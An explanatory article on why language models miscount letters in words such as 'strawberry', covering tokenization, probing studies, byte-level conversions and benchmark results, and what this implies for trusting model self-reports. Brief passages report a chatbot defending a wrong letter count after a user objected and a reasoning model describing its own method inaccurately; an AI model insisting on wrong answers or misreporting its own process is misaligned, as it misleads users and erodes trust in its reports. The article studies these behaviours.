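# Why language models misreport the text in front of them, and what this means for trusting their self-reports

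## What a language model receives when it reads text

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and predicts how it continues. These models draft contracts, write software and prove theorems, yet for several years many of them answered "two" when asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", which has three. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) lists the question among the classic ways to trick a model and gives "2" as the answer of most models at the time. Many newer models answer it correctly, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) reports that recent models still make mistakes on small variants of it. *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* (Dellinger, 2026) describes a new OpenAI voice model that counted two e's in "seventeen", which has four, though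 a model that takes in speech is a less clear example than one that takes in text.

The error is odd because the word is in the question, whereas a model that gets a date or a citation wrong has failed to recall something from outside the conversation. A person who made this error would have to be careless, unable to read, or lying, but none of these fits a program that uses the word correctly in a recipe and can usually spell it on request. The error also raises the question of how far to trust the same program's statements about things nobody can check by looking, such as how it reached an answer. Much of the explanation begins with the fact that the model does not receive text as letters.

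### How a tokenizer cuts text

Before a language model receives a user's text, a fixed program called a tokenizer cuts the text into chunks called tokens and replaces each token with a number. A token is often a word or part of a word, and sometimes a single character.

A model generates text one token at a time, and each prediction takes computation, so using single letters as tokens would be inefficient. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, give the example of a short answer that would take 25 predictions letter by letter but takes 6 with the tokens of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Whole words don't work well either, because no list of words is ever complete. Designers therefore choose units between the two, and most use some version of byte-pair encoding, which builds longer units out of common pairs of shorter ones. Philip Gage published it in 1994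 as a way to compress data. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to split words, because translation systems at the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not handle a rare name or a long German compound.

Hugging Face's online course page *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* gives a toy example of the procedure. Suppose the training text contains only five words: "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. The starting vocabulary is the seven letters in these words: b, g, h, n, p, s and u. The program counts every pair of neighbouring units, joins the most frequent pair into a new unit, adds that unit to the vocabulary, and counts again.

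| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token | "hugs" becomes | "pun" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | h, u, g, s | p, u, n |
| 1 | u + g | 20 | ug | h, ug, s | p, u, n |
| 2 | u + n | 16 | un | h, ug, s | p, un |
| 3 | h + ug | 15 | hug | hug, s | p, un |

The designer chooses how many merges to run, which sets the vocabulary size. Seven letters and three merges make ten tokens. To split a new word, the tokenizer breaks it into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. For example, it splits "bug", which never occurred in the training text, into "b" and "ug". Production tokenizers are built the same way, but with many thousands of merges. GPT-2 and its successors start from the 256 possible values of a byte instead of an alphabet, so they can split any text.

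If we number the ten tokens from 0 in the order they entered the vocabulary, "hugs" becomes the list 9, 5 and "bug" becomes 0, 7. Both words contain the letter g, which is number 1, but neither list contains a 1. The tokenizer works with letters throughout, but it passes these numbers to the model instead.

The same thing happens to "strawberry". GPT-4's tokenizer splits it into "str", "aw" and "berry", and the model receives the numbers 496, 675 and 15717. *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (legoktm, 2024) shows this with OpenAI's visualisation tool. The first token contains one r and the third contains two. Even people who write about tokenization make mistakes. Conde and colleagues print the GPT-4o split as "str", "raw" and "berry" and count one, one and two r's, which makes four. This is evidently a misprint, since the pieces do not spell the word.

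The split also depends on details that a human reader hardly notices. Rabe and colleagues list variants of "strawberry" with a capital, a leading space, a bracket or a comma, and count 22 distinct tokens among them. The various forms of "Apple" have eleven entries in GPT-4's vocabulary. A model has to learn separately that each of these tokens belongs to the same word with the same spelling. The splits also don't follow the meaningful parts of words. In *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, Haslett shows that "encodings" is split into "enc" and "odings", but in capitals it becomes "EN", "COD" and "INGS". "Government", "governance" and "governor" are one token each, so they share no tokens.

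Larger vocabularies hide more of the structure inside words, because more words fit into a single token. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens and GPT-4o's has about 200,000. Haslett tested the effect on Chinese characters, many of which contain a component, the semantic radical, that hints at the meaning. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 were less accurate on characters encoded as one token than on characters split into several.

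Tokenization preserves the information in the text. Anyone with the vocabulary table can turn 496, 675, 15717 back into ten letters without error, and the tokenizer does this when it displays a model's answer. But the model doesn't receive the table as input. A tokenization blind spot is a property of the text that the tokens leave out and that the model therefore has to infer.

### From a token number to an answer

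The model uses the number 15717 only to look up an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token "berry" and that training has adjusted. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that embeddings are hundreds to thousands of numbers long. Tokens that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings, so "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "democracy". Training shapes embeddings according to how tokens are used, and they reflect spelling only as far as it helps with prediction.

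The embedding then passes through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum. In simplified notation, for one token position,

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Aₖ + Mₖ

Here h₀ is the embedding, and hₖ is the hidden state after layer k, a list of numbers as long as the embedding. The term Aₖ comes from attention, the part of the layer that moves information between positions. Attention computes a weight for each position the token can draw on, then adds a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. The term Mₖ comes from a small network that works on each position separately. Each layer adds to the previous hidden state, so the last hidden state equals the embedding plus all the Aₖ and Mₖ terms.

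At the position of "berry", attention can bring in information from "str" and "aw", so that the hidden state represents the fruit instead of berries in general. Several studies that Haslett reviews place this reassembly of words in the early layers. This helps explain the lopsided performance, because by the middle layers the model may have an excellent representation of what a strawberry is, but little about a word's spelling can be inferred from its meaning.

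After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position of the text into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The system converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick one token, perhaps "2". Each run through the layers is called a forward pass. The system appends the token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. The model's context is all the text it is given for a forward pass, including its own earlier output.

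So the input contains the identity of each token and the order of the tokens. For "strawberry" it does not contain:

- the letters, or how many of them are r's;
- the length, which is 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 characters;
- the fact that "berry" begins at the sixth character;
- the distance from the start of the line, which requires the lengths of all the tokens since the last line break.

Any of these would be easy to work out from a table of spellings or token lengths. The model can only build a substitute for such a table from its training text, which contains dictionaries, rhymes, typing errors and people spelling out their names. Models learn a good deal this way, and they identify the letters in tokens far better than chance. A model may therefore have information that is not in its input, and one has to look at its hidden states to find out.

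### Reading the hidden states with a probe

Researchers usually use a linear probe, a very simple model trained to predict one property from another model's hidden states. To look for the number of r's in a word, they would feed a few thousand words to the language model, record the hidden state h at some layer for each word, and fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b comes as close as possible to the true count. Then they would test the formula on words they had held back. If it predicts those counts well, the hidden states contain information about the number of r's in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

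A probe's success is harder to interpret than it looks. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks what a probe's score of 87.8 should be compared with. Even the hidden states of a network with random weights let a probe recover a fair amount. The probe may also have memorised the answers. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training a second probe on labels randomly assigned to the words, then subtracting its score from the first probe's. The random labels have no basis in the hidden states, so a high score on them means that the probe can memorise. Linear probes tend to do well on this test and more complicated ones badly, which is the main reason to prefer linear probes. A probe for the number of r's in a word could also get a respectable score by detecting only the word's length, because long words tend to have more r's.

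A deeper limitation is that researchers train the probe separately, after the model is trained, and the model doesn't use it. A probe may therefore find a property in the hidden states even if that property plays no part in the model's answer. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where the probed property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the task, yet probes could still recover it. A successful probe shows only that the hidden states correlate with the property, and a failed one doesn't prove that the property is absent, since a model may store it in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

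Researchers have to intervene to find out whether the model uses the property. They can push the hidden state along the direction the probe found during a forward pass and see whether the output changes. If a push towards "three" changes the answer from "two" to "three", the direction has some influence on the answer. Barez and colleagues accept this as evidence of cause but not as an explanation, because one push can disturb several properties at once or work through a path that the model does not normally use.

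With both tools, researchers can investigate why a model miscounted in a particular case. The model may have had the right number in none of its layers, or it may have had it in one layer but not used it in the layers that produced the answer. The user gets the same "two" either way, but only the first is a failure to read the word.

### Putting the letters into the context

A model that answers immediately has to do all its spelling and counting within a fixed number of layers. It can get around this by writing out the letters before counting them. If a user types a word with spaces between the letters, legoktm notes, the tokenizer makes each letter a separate token. The same holds when the model writes the letters itself. Once "s t r a w b e r r y" is in the context, it takes up ten tokens, and attention can directly pick out the three that represent r. *A Primer on Large Language Models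 and their Limitations* describes asking the model first to list the letters of the word in order, then to say how often r appears in that list. GPT-4 and GPT-4o then answered correctly.

Reasoning that a model writes out before its answer is a chain of thought, and later models produce it without a request. It changes the task. The hard part is now to recall the spelling, which the model must still supply from what it learned in training, and the counting has something to work on. (A model that can run program code has another way out, because code operates on characters. When legoktm wrote, the user still had to know to ask for it.)

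However, a model that has the letters in view can still miscount them. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) reproduces an answer in which an ordinary model wrote out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y correctly, reported one R, and in the next step gave the total as two. In a transcript from *The First Impression Problem* (2025), a model trained to reason at length spells the word correctly, then objects that it has always thought there were two R's. It spells the word again as S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-Y and concludes that there are three R's. That string has only two, so the correct total cannot have come from it. After more wavering, the model settles on three. *The First Impression Problem* attributes this behaviour to the model leaning towards an answer before it starts reasoning, which then competes with the reasoning even though the letters are available.

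### What a self-report can be about

In the same transcript, the model also describes its own procedure, in statements that a letter counter cannot check. It writes that it will look up the spelling, and that the word sounds like two R's when it says it "out loud", although it had no voice.

A self-report is a model's statement about its context, output, knowledge, method or internal state. Each of these subjects calls for different evidence.

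| What the statement is about | Example | What it has to agree with |
|---|---|---|
| The context | "The word in your question has two r's." | The text, which anyone can count |
| The model's own output | "My summary is 100 words long." | The finished summary, which anyone can count |
| Its method | "I went through the word letter by letter." | The computation that produced the answer |
| Its internal states | "I was leaning towards two before I began to spell." | The hidden states at that moment |

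Tokenization directly affects what a model can report about its context and its output. Both are definite texts with some properties that the tokens leave out, and a person can check those properties with a ruler or a short script. When a model gives the length of its summary as "100 words", the figure is a prediction until the model has written the summary, and only then a claim about text in its context.

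A model's method and internal states were never text, so tokenization does not hide them. The written reasoning is some evidence about method, but the case of the missing R shows that a correct conclusion can follow steps that do not support it. A model does not receive a description of its own layers the way it receives a question. Experiments have to establish whether it can draw on a hidden state to describe that state accurately.

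People judge such statements by accuracy and by honesty, which are easy to confuse. A statement is accurate if it is true, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. A model that answers "two" when the answer is three is inaccurate, but it is dishonest only if it believes the answer is three. Showing that would require evidence of its beliefs other than the answer itself. A probe that finds "three" in the hidden states would be relevant but not enough, because the model may not use that number in anything it does, and a number it doesn't use is a poor candidate for a belief.

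Introspection is a self-report that accurately describes an internal state and was caused by that state, through some route inside the model. Suppose a chatbot miscounts the r's in "strawberry" and explains, correctly, that it processes text as tokens. A model that had only learned this explanation from the many online articles about the mistake would say the same thing, whatever had happened inside it on this occasion.

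Everyday descriptions of these errors tend to skip such distinctions. In September 2026, a viral video showed ChatGPT miscounting the e's in a word and then defending its count when the user objected. The video does not establish that the model was trying to deceive the user, but a news headline, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026), presents the exchange that way.

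## Spelling: letters the model must infer, and letters it is given

Language models can usually spell a word that they receive as a single number. Spelling is the simplest of the tokenization blind spots because a token's spelling never changes. Answering most other questions about letters depends on knowing the spelling. For example, a model with no access to the letters of "strawberry" could only guess how many are r's.

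### How training text gives the spelling away

Training runs a model over a huge amount of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make each actual next token slightly more probable. Some of that text spells words out. For example, a surname may appear as one token and then again letter by letter. The model can predict those letters only if it has learned to link them to the token. Such passages are rare, and many tokens probably never appear in one.

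Ordinary text contains weaker hints, but far more of them. Rabe and colleagues show that when "STRAWBERRY" is written in capitals after a quotation mark, GPT-4's tokenizer splits it into 'S, TR, AW, B and ERRY, which makes the B a separate token. People write much the same things about strawberries with or without capitals, so the model benefits from treating the different splits alike, and in doing so it can learn that a b follows "aw". Typing errors help in a similar way, since "strawbery" is split into different tokens but appears in the same recipes. Learning spelling this way is slow, especially in languages with many word endings. The forms of the German adjective "hoch" (high), from "hohe" to "höchstes", involve 19 distinct tokens.

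Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, manipulated the training text and the tokenizer, and traced models' knowledge of spelling to the tokenizer's merge rules and to links between the form of words and their meaning. In the previous section's toy tokenizer, the first merge rule joins u and g, so the token "u" never comes directly before the token "g". Which tokens can be adjacent therefore depends on their letters, and a model learns this pattern as it learns to predict the next token. Form and meaning are linked in English words ending in "ly", which are mostly adverbs, so a model that has learned that a word is used as an adverb has some evidence about its last two letters.

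In 2022, Ayush Kaushal and Kyle Mahowald trained classifiers to tell from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter. The classifiers did well, and better on larger models. Kaushal and Mahowald attributed the result partly to related words being split into tokens in different ways, and partly to some letters tending to appear in certain parts of speech. Itay Itzhak and Omer Levy set a harder test the same year, in which a probe had to spell the whole token from its embedding. It correctly spelled up to about a third of the vocabulary of RoBERTa, a 2019 model. So an embedding can carry a lot of information about which letters a token contains without reliably giving its full spelling.

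### Spelling one token, layer by layer

Current models can spell much more than a third of their vocabulary, so they must get the remaining letters from somewhere. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, looked for that source in four models of about seven billion parameters each. They tested single tokens of at least five lowercase letters that begin a word, including fragments such as "libert" and "immedi". They excluded words of several tokens, because a split such as "token" plus "s" reveals the last letter. The prompt showed three worked examples ("hello", "world" and "orange") and then the token, and an answer counted as correct only if every letter was right.

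Meta's LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens correctly, while Amber-6.7B spelled only 58.86% correctly. The models have different vocabularies, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time. Accuracy fell with each later letter, though it was still above 70% at the fifth. Token length made little difference.

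Hiraoka and Inui then trained a probe for each of the first five letters. Given only a token's embedding, the probe for the first letter was right more than 80% of the time in the three models with large vocabularies, and the probes for later letters did progressively worse. In Amber, which has the smallest vocabulary, even the first letter was hard to recover. The probes were nonlinear because a linear one could not extract the letters, and a more flexible probe deserves more suspicion. They were tested on tokens they had not seen in training, which rules out plain memorising. But "govern" may have been in the training set when "governor" was in the test set, and words with similar meanings and similar embeddings often start with the same letter. The 80% may therefore overstate how much the embedding contains about spelling itself.

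Hiraoka and Inui repeated the test on the models' hidden states. For the third letter of "token", for example, they probed the hidden state at the point where the model had written "t" and "o" and was about to produce "k". The probes partly recovered the letters from the early layers and did worse on the middle layers. Accuracy then rose sharply at what they call the "breakthrough" layer, which is a little less than halfway through the stack in LLaMA3-8B and later in Gemma-7B. At the last layer, the probes were about as accurate as the models' own spelling.

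Some of that last result is automatic, because a model about to write "k" must have "k" in its final hidden state. The location of the jump is more informative, because in three of the four models it occurs in the layer where attention to the original token is strongest. This fits a simple sequence in which the model first identifies the task as spelling, then attends to the token and retrieves the next letter. The letters already written also help. After l, i, b, e, r, a "t" would be a fair guess even without seeing the token, and Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the later layers work rather like a language model for single letters.

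The researchers also switched off, for each letter position, the 100 neurons in LLaMA3-8B that contributed most to the right letter. A neuron here is a single unit of the small network in each layer. Accuracy fell modestly for the first two letters and more steeply from the third on, so the model uses these neurons when it spells.

On this evidence, spelling is a learned routine that runs from the first letter to the last. That would explain why, in earlier studies, models that spell a whole token correctly often fail when asked for the letter at one position. Uzan and Pinter found in *CharBench* (2026) that this failure gets more common with longer tokens. To name the fourth letter, the model needs a result from the middle of the routine before it has written anything. In such a case the model has the information but can't readily access it.

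### Why the skill comes late

In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2025) built 19 synthetic tasks that isolate reasoning about characters and followed models through training on them. The abilities appeared suddenly and only late in training, whereas one would expect slow and steady progress if models had to piece letters together from scattered hints.

They describe the difficulty as low mutual information, which means that one variable reveals little about another. Tokenization itself loses no information, so the shortage has to be in the training text, where tokens reveal little about letters.

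They explain the suddenness using percolation theory, which studies how networks join up. If random pairs of 1,000 points are linked one at a time, nearly all the points are still in small, separate clusters after 300 links. At around 500 links, one cluster starts to absorb the others, and after 1,000 links it contains about 80% of the points. The links are added at a steady rate, but the share of points in the largest cluster rises suddenly.

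*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) applied this idea to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on an artificial language. Performance on several narrow tasks improved abruptly when the models learned the grammar and type rules that all those tasks relied on. For spelling, we can picture tokens and letters as the points, and each piece of text that reveals a token's letters as a link. A few links give the model isolated facts about particular tokens, while a connected network would let it apply what it has learned from some tokens to others.

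Cosma and colleagues conclude that learning the letters of a token is not fundamentally different from learning commonsense knowledge. On this view, a model learns that "berry" contains two r's in the same way it learns that berries grow on bushes, by gathering the fact from text that seldom states it. The percolation account matches the learning curves, but this is weaker evidence than observing the links form inside a model. The account does help explain Hiraoka and Inui's finding that models of around three billion parameters could not spell tokens accurately enough to be worth studying. Cosma and colleagues also propose a small change to the architecture that gives the model character information, and report that it significantly improves reasoning about characters.

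### Converting a trained model to bytes

A more direct way to test whether tokenization causes letter errors is to give a model individual letters as input. If tokenization is the cause, the model should then make fewer errors. The test should compare the same model before and after the change, because differences between unrelated models could also come from their size or training.

In October 2026 the journal *Nature* published a method for making that change, called byteification. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and in English one letter takes one byte. LMU Munich's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that the method takes less than 1% of the usual training. In the preprint, *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe how they built new parts around the layers of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The converted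 model, Bolmo, processes text as follows.

1. It looks up an embedding for every byte. To this it adds the old embedding of the longest token that ends at that byte, which at the last letter of "strawberry" might be the embedding of "berry".
2. A small network reads the bytes in order and adds information from earlier bytes to each one.
3. Another component groups the bytes into patches. It has learned to cut where the old tokenizer cut, and it can look one byte ahead when it does so.
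4. The original layers of Olmo 3 run once per patch, starting from the representation of the patch's last byte.
5. A further small network turns the output of those layers into predictions of single bytes.

Most of the model still works on chunks about the size of tokens, but its input for each chunk now depends on the chunk's letters.

Minixhofer and colleagues trained the model in two stages. They first froze the original layers and trained the new parts to reproduce the old model's behaviour, using 9.8 billion tokens' worth of text. They then trained everything together on another 39.3 billion tokens' worth, so that the original layers could learn to use the letters.

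They measured the effect with CUTE, a set of English tasks such as spelling a word or deleting, inserting and swapping letters in it, and with EXECUTE, which extends CUTE to other languages. Because their training text included CUTE-style exercises on 150,000 words that do not occur in the test, they also trained the unconverted Olmo 3 on the same text as a control.

| Accuracy (%) | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3 after training on the same text | Bolmo |
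|---|---|---|---|
| CUTE | 56.9 | 72.9 | 78.6 |
| EXECUTE | 55.1 | 69.2 | 71.6 |

Bolmo beats the original model by 21.7 points on CUTE, but the model that still reads tokens gains 16.0 of those points after the same training. Reading bytes accounts for the other 5.7 points, and for only 2.4 of the 16.5 points on EXECUTE. The spelling exercises in that training made up about 0.04% of the text. In the university's announcement, Valentin Hofmann, the study's last author, says the converted models are much better at spelling a word backwards. Reversing words was one of the exercises, so that improvement may come partly from practice.

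Bytes do matter, since Bolmo still did better than a model with the same practice. But Minixhofer and colleagues observed that byte models learned about letters within the short training schedule only when the exercises were included. Three byte-level models that other groups had trained from scratch scored between 50.8% and 54.2% on CUTE, below the ordinary Olmo 3, so receiving the letters did not by itself make those models good at handling them. Minixhofer and colleagues suspect that Olmo 3 did better because it had seen more text.

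### Which errors go away

CUTE averages over very different tasks, but *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a second conversion task by task. The team converted Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B without patches, so all its layers run once for every byte. The vocabulary shrank from 248,320 entries to 384. The old vocabulary already contained the 256 single bytes, so the team could delete the rest and continue training, first on dictionaries and conversations, then mostly on encyclopedia text. The table shows some of the scores when the model answers without writing out its reasoning.

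| Task, accuracy (%) | Tokens | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| **English** | | |
| Spell a word | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Say whether a word contains a letter | 83.8 | 94.0 |
| Delete a letter | 67.5 | 82.8 |
| Substitute a letter | 37.2 | 71.2 |
| Insert a letter | 21.2 | 44.2 |
| Swap two letters | 11.0 | 22.5 |
| **Chinese** | | |
| Count a character | 12.0 | 36.5 |
| Name the character at a given position | 23.0 | 24.5 |
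| Reverse the characters | 6.0 | 25.5 |
| Pick the character that sounds the same | 96.5 | 57.5 |

The token model was already perfect at plain spelling, so the byte model could not improve on it. The byte model's large gains are in editing. Substituting a letter requires a model to produce a spelling that differs from the one it learned, and byte input seems to help with that. But the byte model still fails at more than three quarters of the swaps and miscounts characters nearly two times out of three. Tokenization can't explain these errors, because the byte model receives every letter.

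The Chinese results are puzzling. On Chinese Wikipedia, 64% of the original model's tokens are single characters, so its input was often already split into the units it had to count, yet it got only 12% of the counts right. Bytes are not an obvious improvement, since a Chinese character takes three of them. Part of the gain may come from the further training, which included a dictionary of 12,126 characters. Zhang and colleagues did not give the token model the same training, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of bytes from the effect of training, whereas the Bolmo comparison can.

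Writing the letters out helps a model more than receiving them as input. When Zhang and colleagues let the original token model reason before answering, its average on CUTE rose from 75.2% to 89.4%, while the byte model without reasoning reached 84.0%. On their Chinese tasks, reasoning raised the token model's score from 54.4% to 87.8%, compared with 64.0% for the byte model without reasoning. When both models reasoned, the byte model led on CUTE by less than two points. The token model often needed hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning, even to delete one letter.

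The conversion also made the model worse at pronunciation and stroke counts. A character's pronunciation is in neither its token nor its bytes, so both models had to learn it. The original had learned to associate it with tokens for whole characters, and the converted model had to relearn it from three bytes. It only partly succeeded, and its accuracy at picking characters that sound alike dropped from 96.5% to 57.5%. Reasoning did not restore this knowledge to the original model's level.

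### Spelling without giving up tokens

Two other methods keep the tokens and change how the model learns about them. One, *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025), varies how the training text is split. After tokenization, a short program picks a token at random and replaces it with two smaller tokens from the same vocabulary that spell the same string, so "example" may become "exam" and "ple". By default, it makes 100 attempts for every 1,000 tokens, and the resulting pieces can be split again. The model then sees the same word split in many ways, which gives it more of the spelling hints that capitals and typing errors provide by accident.

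Sims and colleagues trained small models of 50 million parameters with and without the random splits, then trained both on word games, such as choosing which of four words has the most n's or is the longest. Models with the random splits soon answered almost perfectly, but models with ordinary tokenization never reached high accuracy. The games used ordinary tokens for both, so the difference must come from what the models learned in the earlier training. After practice on short letter strings, the models with random splits could also find longer ones, while the others did much worse.

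The method also works on finished models. Sims and colleagues gave GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, 7,000 further training steps with random splits, and it then learned the games far better. The same number of steps with ordinary tokens had no effect. This complements the control for Bolmo, where practice on letter tasks accounted for most of the improvement. In the StochasTok experiments, both models got the same practice, but only the one whose earlier training had exposed the inside of tokens could make full use of it. We don't yet know whether this holds for models hundreds of times larger, since they have already picked up much of the spelling from the volume of text they were trained on.

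Spelling bee embeddings, the proposal of Rabe and colleagues, supply the letters along with the token. Each token t gets the embedding

e(t) = ½ [ u(t) + (1/α) Σᵢ R(bᵢ, i) ]

Here u(t) is an ordinary learned embedding. The sum runs over the token's first 16 bytes, and R(bᵢ, i) is a learned embedding of the i-th byte, marked with its position. The constant α keeps the two parts at a similar size. The number of tokens doesn't change, so the extra computation is negligible.

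Rabe and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch on the same text in the same order. In the largest pair, with about 800 million parameters, the new embeddings raised accuracy at counting a letter in a word from 12.6% to 27.4%, and accuracy at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%. The model with the new embeddings still got nearly three quarters of the counts wrong, even though its embeddings contained every letter. It gave the right answer for "strawberry", while the other model answered "2". Neither model could reverse any of the words, and both wrote them forwards instead, giving "wheat" rather than "taehw".

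The new embeddings also made the models slightly better at predicting text in general, an improvement equivalent to about 8% of the training computation. Most of this benefit does not depend on correct spelling. Giving each token the letters of another, randomly chosen token still lowered the test loss, a measure of prediction error, from 2.912 to 2.901, while the correct letters lowered it to 2.897. Itzhak and Levy had tried something similar in 2022 and found that adding spelling information made almost no difference to how fast a model learned to predict text. If that is right, ordinary training does little to make a model learn letters thoroughly, and it will mostly learn them where the text or the exercises require it.

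### What the changes cost

Reading pure bytes is slow, because English text has more than four times as many bytes as tokens and the converted Qwen model runs all its layers for each byte. On the same hardware, Zhang and colleagues measured a drop from 115 English characters per second to 24. With a Chinese input of 65,536 bytes, the wait for the first output rose from 4.5 seconds to almost 30. The conversion took 178.6 hours on eight high-end processors. The model also lost languages that were missing from its further training. In a small test without reasoning, it could still write properly in 11 of 22 languages, compared with 21 for the original. It also sometimes failed to stop, reaching the length limit in 53 of 100 attempts on one task, compared with 33 for the original.

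Patches avoid most of the slowdown. Bolmo produces about 125 bytes per second, compared with about 150 for Olmo 3. Its average mathematics score fell from 55.3% to 48.9%, but most of that loss comes from the further training, since the Olmo 3 model trained further on the same text fell to 49.8%.

StochasTok adds only a light processing step and did not measurably lower scores on standard language tests. Spelling bee embeddings take almost no extra computation to run, but nobody has yet shown how to add them to a finished model, so a developer would have to adopt them before training. According to Minixhofer and colleagues, all leading language models still read tokens at the end of 2025. Byte models had not yet become a practical alternative, according to LMU Munich's announcement of October 2026.

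## Counting letters and finding their positions

How the tokenizer cuts a word has little to do with whether a model counts a letter correctly, but it does affect how well the model finds a letter's position. The usual explanation of the "strawberry" error, that the model receives tokens instead of letters, is therefore incomplete. If it were complete, a model's errors should depend on how the tokenizer cuts a word, and a model that receives each letter as its own token should count well, but both predictions are only partly right.

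### Why a position is harder than a count

Uzan and Pinter built CharBench from 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters, sampled from a general collection of text. It has two counting tasks and two position tasks. The table shows each task worked out for "strawberry", which GPT-4 splits into the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". Positions start at 0, as in CharBench.

| Question | What the model needs | Answer |
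|---|---|---|
| How often does r occur? | The r's in each token: 1 + 0 + 2 | 3 |
| How many different letters are there? | The different letters in each token, minus one because r is in two tokens: 3 + 2 + 4 − 1 | 8 |
| Where is the first r? | The letters before it in "str": 2 | 2 |
| Where is the last r? | The lengths of "str" and "aw", plus the letters before the last r in "berry": 3 + 2 + 3 | 8 |

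The number of r's in the word is the sum of the r's in each token, regardless of the order of the letters inside a token. If the tokenizer cut the word into "straw" and "berry", the sum would be 1 + 2, still three. To find the position of the last r, the model needs the lengths of all the earlier tokens and the order of the letters in "berry". That order matters because the r could be in any of five places in "berry", whereas a one-letter token has only one.

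Uzan and Pinter told seven models to reply with only the final number, so their scores measure answers given at once, without written reasoning.

| Accuracy (%) | Count a letter | Count different letters | Find first occurrence | Find last occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 63.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.5 | 57.3 | 57.9 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.2 | 44.8 | 54.2 | 41.0 |
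| GPT-4o mini | 82.5 | 47.3 | 42.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.1 | 52.1 | 29.0 | 20.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.9 | 43.1 | 34.1 | 20.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 71.7 | 30.6 | 20.8 | 15.9 |

Counting how many times a letter appears in a word, as in the well-known question about the r's in "strawberry", was the easiest of the four tasks. On average, the models got 77% of these counts right but found the last occurrence of a letter only 32% of the time.

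Uzan and Pinter then correlated correct answers with properties of the word. For GPT-4o, counting a letter correctly has a correlation of −0.34 with the true count and 0.01 with the number of tokens. GPT-4o therefore does worse when a letter occurs four times than when it occurs once, but about equally well whether the word is one token or three. For positions, its strongest correlation is with the length of the token that contains the letter, at −0.25 for the first occurrence and −0.26 for the last.

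These effects are modest. The true count accounts for about 12% of the variation in whether GPT-4o counts a letter correctly (the square of the −0.34 correlation), and token length accounts for 6 or 7% on the position tasks. The finding about positions also holds better for GPT-4o than for the other models. Averaged over all seven, success at finding the first occurrence correlates more strongly with how far into the word the letter is (−0.31) than with the length of its token (−0.23). Three of the weaker models were much better at finding the last occurrence when it was near the end of the word, probably because they tend to name positions that are too late.

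Guessing may also explain part of the link between accuracy and the true count. The models tended to count too low, and a model that defaults to "1" or "2" when uncertain will do better on low counts without counting anything. Several models were also much better at counting the distinct letters in a word when few letters repeated. If none repeat, the answer is the length of the word, so a model can get it right without checking for repetition.

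A model also has to work out a word's length. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, trained linear probes on 16 open models. When a word appears in a sentence with no question about it, the probes can read its first and last letters from the hidden states at its tokens, but they predict its length no better than a guess based on the set of letters in the word. When the prompt includes a question about the length, the probes can read it at the position where the model is about to answer. A model asked for the position of a letter may likewise have to work out the token lengths while answering.

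### Giving the model single letters

Xu and Ma (2025), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested whether nine models counted letters better when words were split into letters for them. Using 500 English words, they put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, and in another version they forced the tokenizer to pass each word on as single-letter tokens. Neither change noticeably improved the counts, and some models did worse. Xu and Ma concluded that tokenization does not cause the errors.

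Xu and Ma also rejected two other explanations. The first is that models have had too little training on individual letters. When Xu and Ma spelled out film reviews and Twitter messages letter by letter, models classified the sentiment only slightly less accurately than in normal text, and far better than chance. This shows that models can read spelled-out text, but judging sentiment doesn't require an exact count. The second comes from Gilad Yehudai and colleagues, who proved that the size of a model's embeddings limits its ability to count when there are many different letters. Xu and Ma varied the number of different letters while keeping word length fixed, and found no clear effect on GPT-4o or Llama 3. Accuracy fell instead as words grew beyond ten letters.

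In this experiment, the letter to be counted occurred at least once in every word and 1.22 times on average, so it occurred exactly once in at least 78% of the words. A program that always answered "1" would therefore have beaten all eight open models, which scored between 27.2% and 60.8%. GPT-4o scored 82.4%. The wording of the question also made a large difference. Llama 3 was right 24.6% of the time when Xu and Ma asked how many of a letter "can be found in" a word, and 55.4% when they began with "Can you count". Both prompts contain the same word in the same quotation marks, so the word's tokens can't explain the difference.

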